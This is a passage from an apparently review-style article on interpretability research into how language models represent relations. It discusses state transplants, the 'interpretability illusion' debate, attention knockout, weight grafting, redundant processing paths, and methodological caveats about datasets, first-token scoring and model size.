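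The conflict is smaller when the receiver names only a subject, as in "Given Germany,", yet the states Wang and colleagues inserted still usually produced the right attribute. So the success of transplants does not depend on a clash between two relations. But showing that later layers work normally requires examining what they do, as Variengien and Winsor did for stories.

### Why changing one direction is riskier

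Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a more specific problem, which they call an interpretability illusion. It arises when an experimenter replaces only the part of a state that lies along one direction. If $h_R$ is the receiver's state, $h_D$ the donor's and $v$ a vector of length 1, the new state is

$$\tilde{h} = h_R + (v \cdot h_D - v \cdot h_R)\,v$$

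A transplant along $v$ can change the output as intended only if the two states differ along $v$ and moving along $v$ affects the output. However, $v$ can have these two properties for unrelated reasons.

Their example is a network that copies a number. It turns $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third. Only the third value carries $x$ to the output. The first also varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

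With a receiver at $x = 1$ and a donor at $x = 5$, patching along the direction halfway between the first two values, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, which is the donor's answer, even though the third value has not changed. The patch uses the difference in the first value to activate the second, which is never active in ordinary use.

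Replacing all three values gives $(5, 0, 5)$. The second value stays at zero, and the output of 5 comes through the third value as usual. A full replacement cannot combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one in this way, because it copies the donor's actual value along every direction.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The model has to finish sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone. The right answer is the name that occurs only once, here Mary. They tried to make the model choose the repeated name by patching states at the last token from one sentence into another with the two names in the opposite order. The middle column shows how much of the score gap between the right and wrong names the patch removed. A value above 100 percent means that the wrong name scores higher on average.

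| State changed | Gap removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in an MLP's hidden values | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| All of that MLP's hidden values | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching the direction in the MLP has a sizeable effect, yet replacing everything in the MLP slightly helps the right answer. In the residual stream, patching a direction and replacing everything have roughly the same effect. Makelov and colleagues explain that every update to the last token's state passes through the residual stream, so no earlier signal can bypass a patch there, whereas the normal signal can bypass a single MLP. They also found the illusion for facts in GPT2-XL, where changing one direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but replacing all of the MLP's hidden values had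 a negligible effect.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". One test for the illusion removes the part of a direction that cannot affect the output and checks whether the patch still works. When they applied this test to the third value in the copying network, which the network uses to produce its output, the patched output fell from 5 to 1.8, so a good direction fails the test. They also object that the experiment on facts fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the fitting may have found a direction that only returns the donor's answer.

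The dispute matters little for full transplants, which replace the whole residual stream at the final position without using a fitted direction. It matters more for attempts to move only the relation part of a state. Experimenters who fit that part should test it on countries and relations they didn't use in the fitting.

### Sufficient, but is it necessary?

A successful transplant shows that the donor's state is enough to make later layers produce a capital. In an ordinary run on "The capital of France is", those layers can also attend to the words "capital of" again, so they might make little use of the representation already formed at "is".

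The donor's state comes from an ordinary run, and the experimenter does not alter it. The model therefore carries something at the final position that later layers can use to produce a capital. It is still unclear whether the later layers used it in the donor's own run.

An experimenter could test whether the model needs the relation code by removing it from "The capital of France is", for example by replacing the final-position state with an average over many relations, and letting the remaining layers run. If the model still answered "Paris", it would not have needed the code at that layer. Existing transplants come close to this test because they overwrite the receiver's own code, and the model usually stops answering "German" even though "official language of" is still in the prompt. But they also insert the code for another relation, so the model might have recovered "German" if the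 experimenter had only erased the original code.

Attention knockout tests dependence more directly because it leaves the rest of the run intact. Fierro and colleagues blocked the final position from attending to the non-subject tokens in about 18 percent of the layers at a time. In XGLM, the answer's probability fell most when they blocked this attention in early layers, but blocking it in any later group of layers also lowered the probability. The final position therefore depends on those tokens. The effect in later layers suggests that it keeps taking information from them after the middle layers, instead of relying entirely on a representation formed earlier. Fierro and colleagues caution that this result alone can't determine the path of the relation. The blocked tokens include function words as well as the relation words.

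*Dynamic Weight Grafting* swaps weights instead of states. It finetunes a model on new facts, mostly about invented films, then uses the finetuned weights at some token positions and the original weights at the others. The paper avoids patching states because a patch erases whatever earlier layers contributed at that position, which makes it hard to tell which parts of a model are necessary.

Using the finetuned weights only at the first name in the prompt and at the last token restored nearly all of the finetuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere except those two places left accuracy near zero. In some cases one of the two places was enough. So the last token contributes to ordinary retrieval, but the model can sometimes retrieve the fact with the finetuned weights at the name alone. These results concern where newly learned facts enter the computation, and they don't isolate a relation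 code.

### Several routes to the same fact

Hochman and colleagues found a lot of redundancy in how models prepare the subject. They used 2,000 prompts per model, each with a single-token answer that the model got right. For a prompt like "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they also ran a version about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is English.

They then searched for a short sequence of layers that could process Merkel's name well enough to produce "German":

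1. Start from the initial vector for the name, before any layer has processed it.
2. Feed this vector directly into the highest layer for which the model still answers "German". The layers in between receive the states for Bill Gates, so they cannot supply anything about Merkel.
3. Repeat from the output of that layer, until the name needs no further processing.

The first search had to finish by the layer where the name is normally ready, but a second search could run to the top of the network.

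| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the main path | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the second path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average layer at which the second path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Prompts for which a mixture of the two paths works | 35.4% | 32.8% |

The lengths count the initial vector as a step. The search takes the largest possible jump each time, so it may have missed other paths. The choice of intervention also affects where the second path runs. When the skipped layers received an earlier state for Merkel instead of the states for Gates, that path ended at about layer 18 in Llama and 21 in Qwen.

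These numbers are strong evidence against the idea that a model looks up each fact at a single location, but much weaker evidence against a relation code. Hochman and colleagues intervened on the subject's name and kept the relation fixed. A transplant at the final position instead changes the relation. It leaves the states over "Germany" as they are in an ordinary run, so it does not make the model use a second path for preparing the subject.

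However, even if transplants produce the right capital for many countries, that doesn't establish that the later layers took their usual route. The second paths in the experiment also give the right answers, and Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether ordinary runs use them at all. These paths may be remnants of training. Earlier research found backup attention heads that take over when the usual ones fail, and something similar could happen at the final position. Repeating Variengien and Winsor's comparison of attention heads on remembered facts would directly test whether the later layers work as usual after a transplant.

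### Facts the model knows

The tests mostly use short templates and facts that the model recalls easily. Wang and colleagues collected 22 relations with 5,316 facts and kept only the 3,359 facts (63 percent) that Mistral-7b-instruct completed. This left only 8 of the 44 facts about the evolutions of Pokémon characters.

The filter is a necessary control, but it leaves open whether the code forms the same way for obscure subjects. One could test this by checking whether a transplant into a prompt about a little-known country or province makes the model name a city, whether or not it is the right one.

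The model may associate a subject's name with a different entity from the one in the dataset. Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B seemed to associate the actor Rolf Thommessen with a law firm of the same name, and the star "rho01 Cnc" with computer-controlled machining. A transplant into a prompt about that star could transfer the relation correctly and still fail. This may partly explain why transplants of the constellation relation did worse when Wang and colleagues used prompts that contained only the subject's name, with nothing to indicate that it was a star.

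The templates are less of a concern, because transplants have worked in prompts that put the subject first, prompts that put the relation first, prompts in several languages, and questions about stories. But all of these prompts ask for one fact in plain words. A request that depends on several earlier sentences might not produce a relation representation that can be transplanted as well.

### Answers that begin with the same token

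Many of the studies check only the first token of the answer, which can mislead because different answers may share that token. When Rohweder and colleagues asked OLMo-3-7B which university a person had attended, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. Of the 69 different university names in the data, 29 begin with that word. In 6 of the dataset's 47 relations, more than a quarter of the answers share their first token with another answer. The share is 61 percent for people's mothers and 58 percent for their fathers.

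In a transplant, answers that share a first token would make relation transfer look the same as answer copying. If the donor's subject and the receiver's subject both attended a "University of" somewhere, we can't tell from the first token whose university the model is about to name. The model might not even have retrieved either one, because "University" is a good guess for almost anyone.

This problem mostly doesn't affect the relations behind the strongest results. Few capitals share a first word, although Port Louis, Port Moresby and Port Vila do, and few languages or colours share one. Some studies also required the possible answers to differ, and Agarwal scored the answer the model generated. A study of universities or people's parents would need to let the model finish the name.

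### Small and ageing models

Most of the models in these transplant experiments have fewer than 10 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier. The largest is Llama 2 70b, from 2023. These models are small or old compared with the leading models of late 2026. A transplant requires access to a model's internal states, so outside researchers cannot run one on a model available only through a company's interface.

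The order of outcomes across layers has been stable in models from several developers, which is some reason to expect it in newer ones. Rohweder and colleagues tested seven models, including Qwen3.8 27B, and found that in all of them a relation was easier to approximate linearly when the subject readily evoked the answer. The correlation was 0.55 in Qwen3.8 27B and 0.74 in OLMo-3-7B. This is limited evidence that newer models store a subject's attributes in broadly the same form as older ones, and it does not test whether a relation can be moved between prompts.

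Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The answer may then come hundreds of tokens after the end of the question, and the model may restate the relation several times in between. An experimenter would probably have to transplant the state just before the answer, where Li and colleagues found that task representations transfer best.
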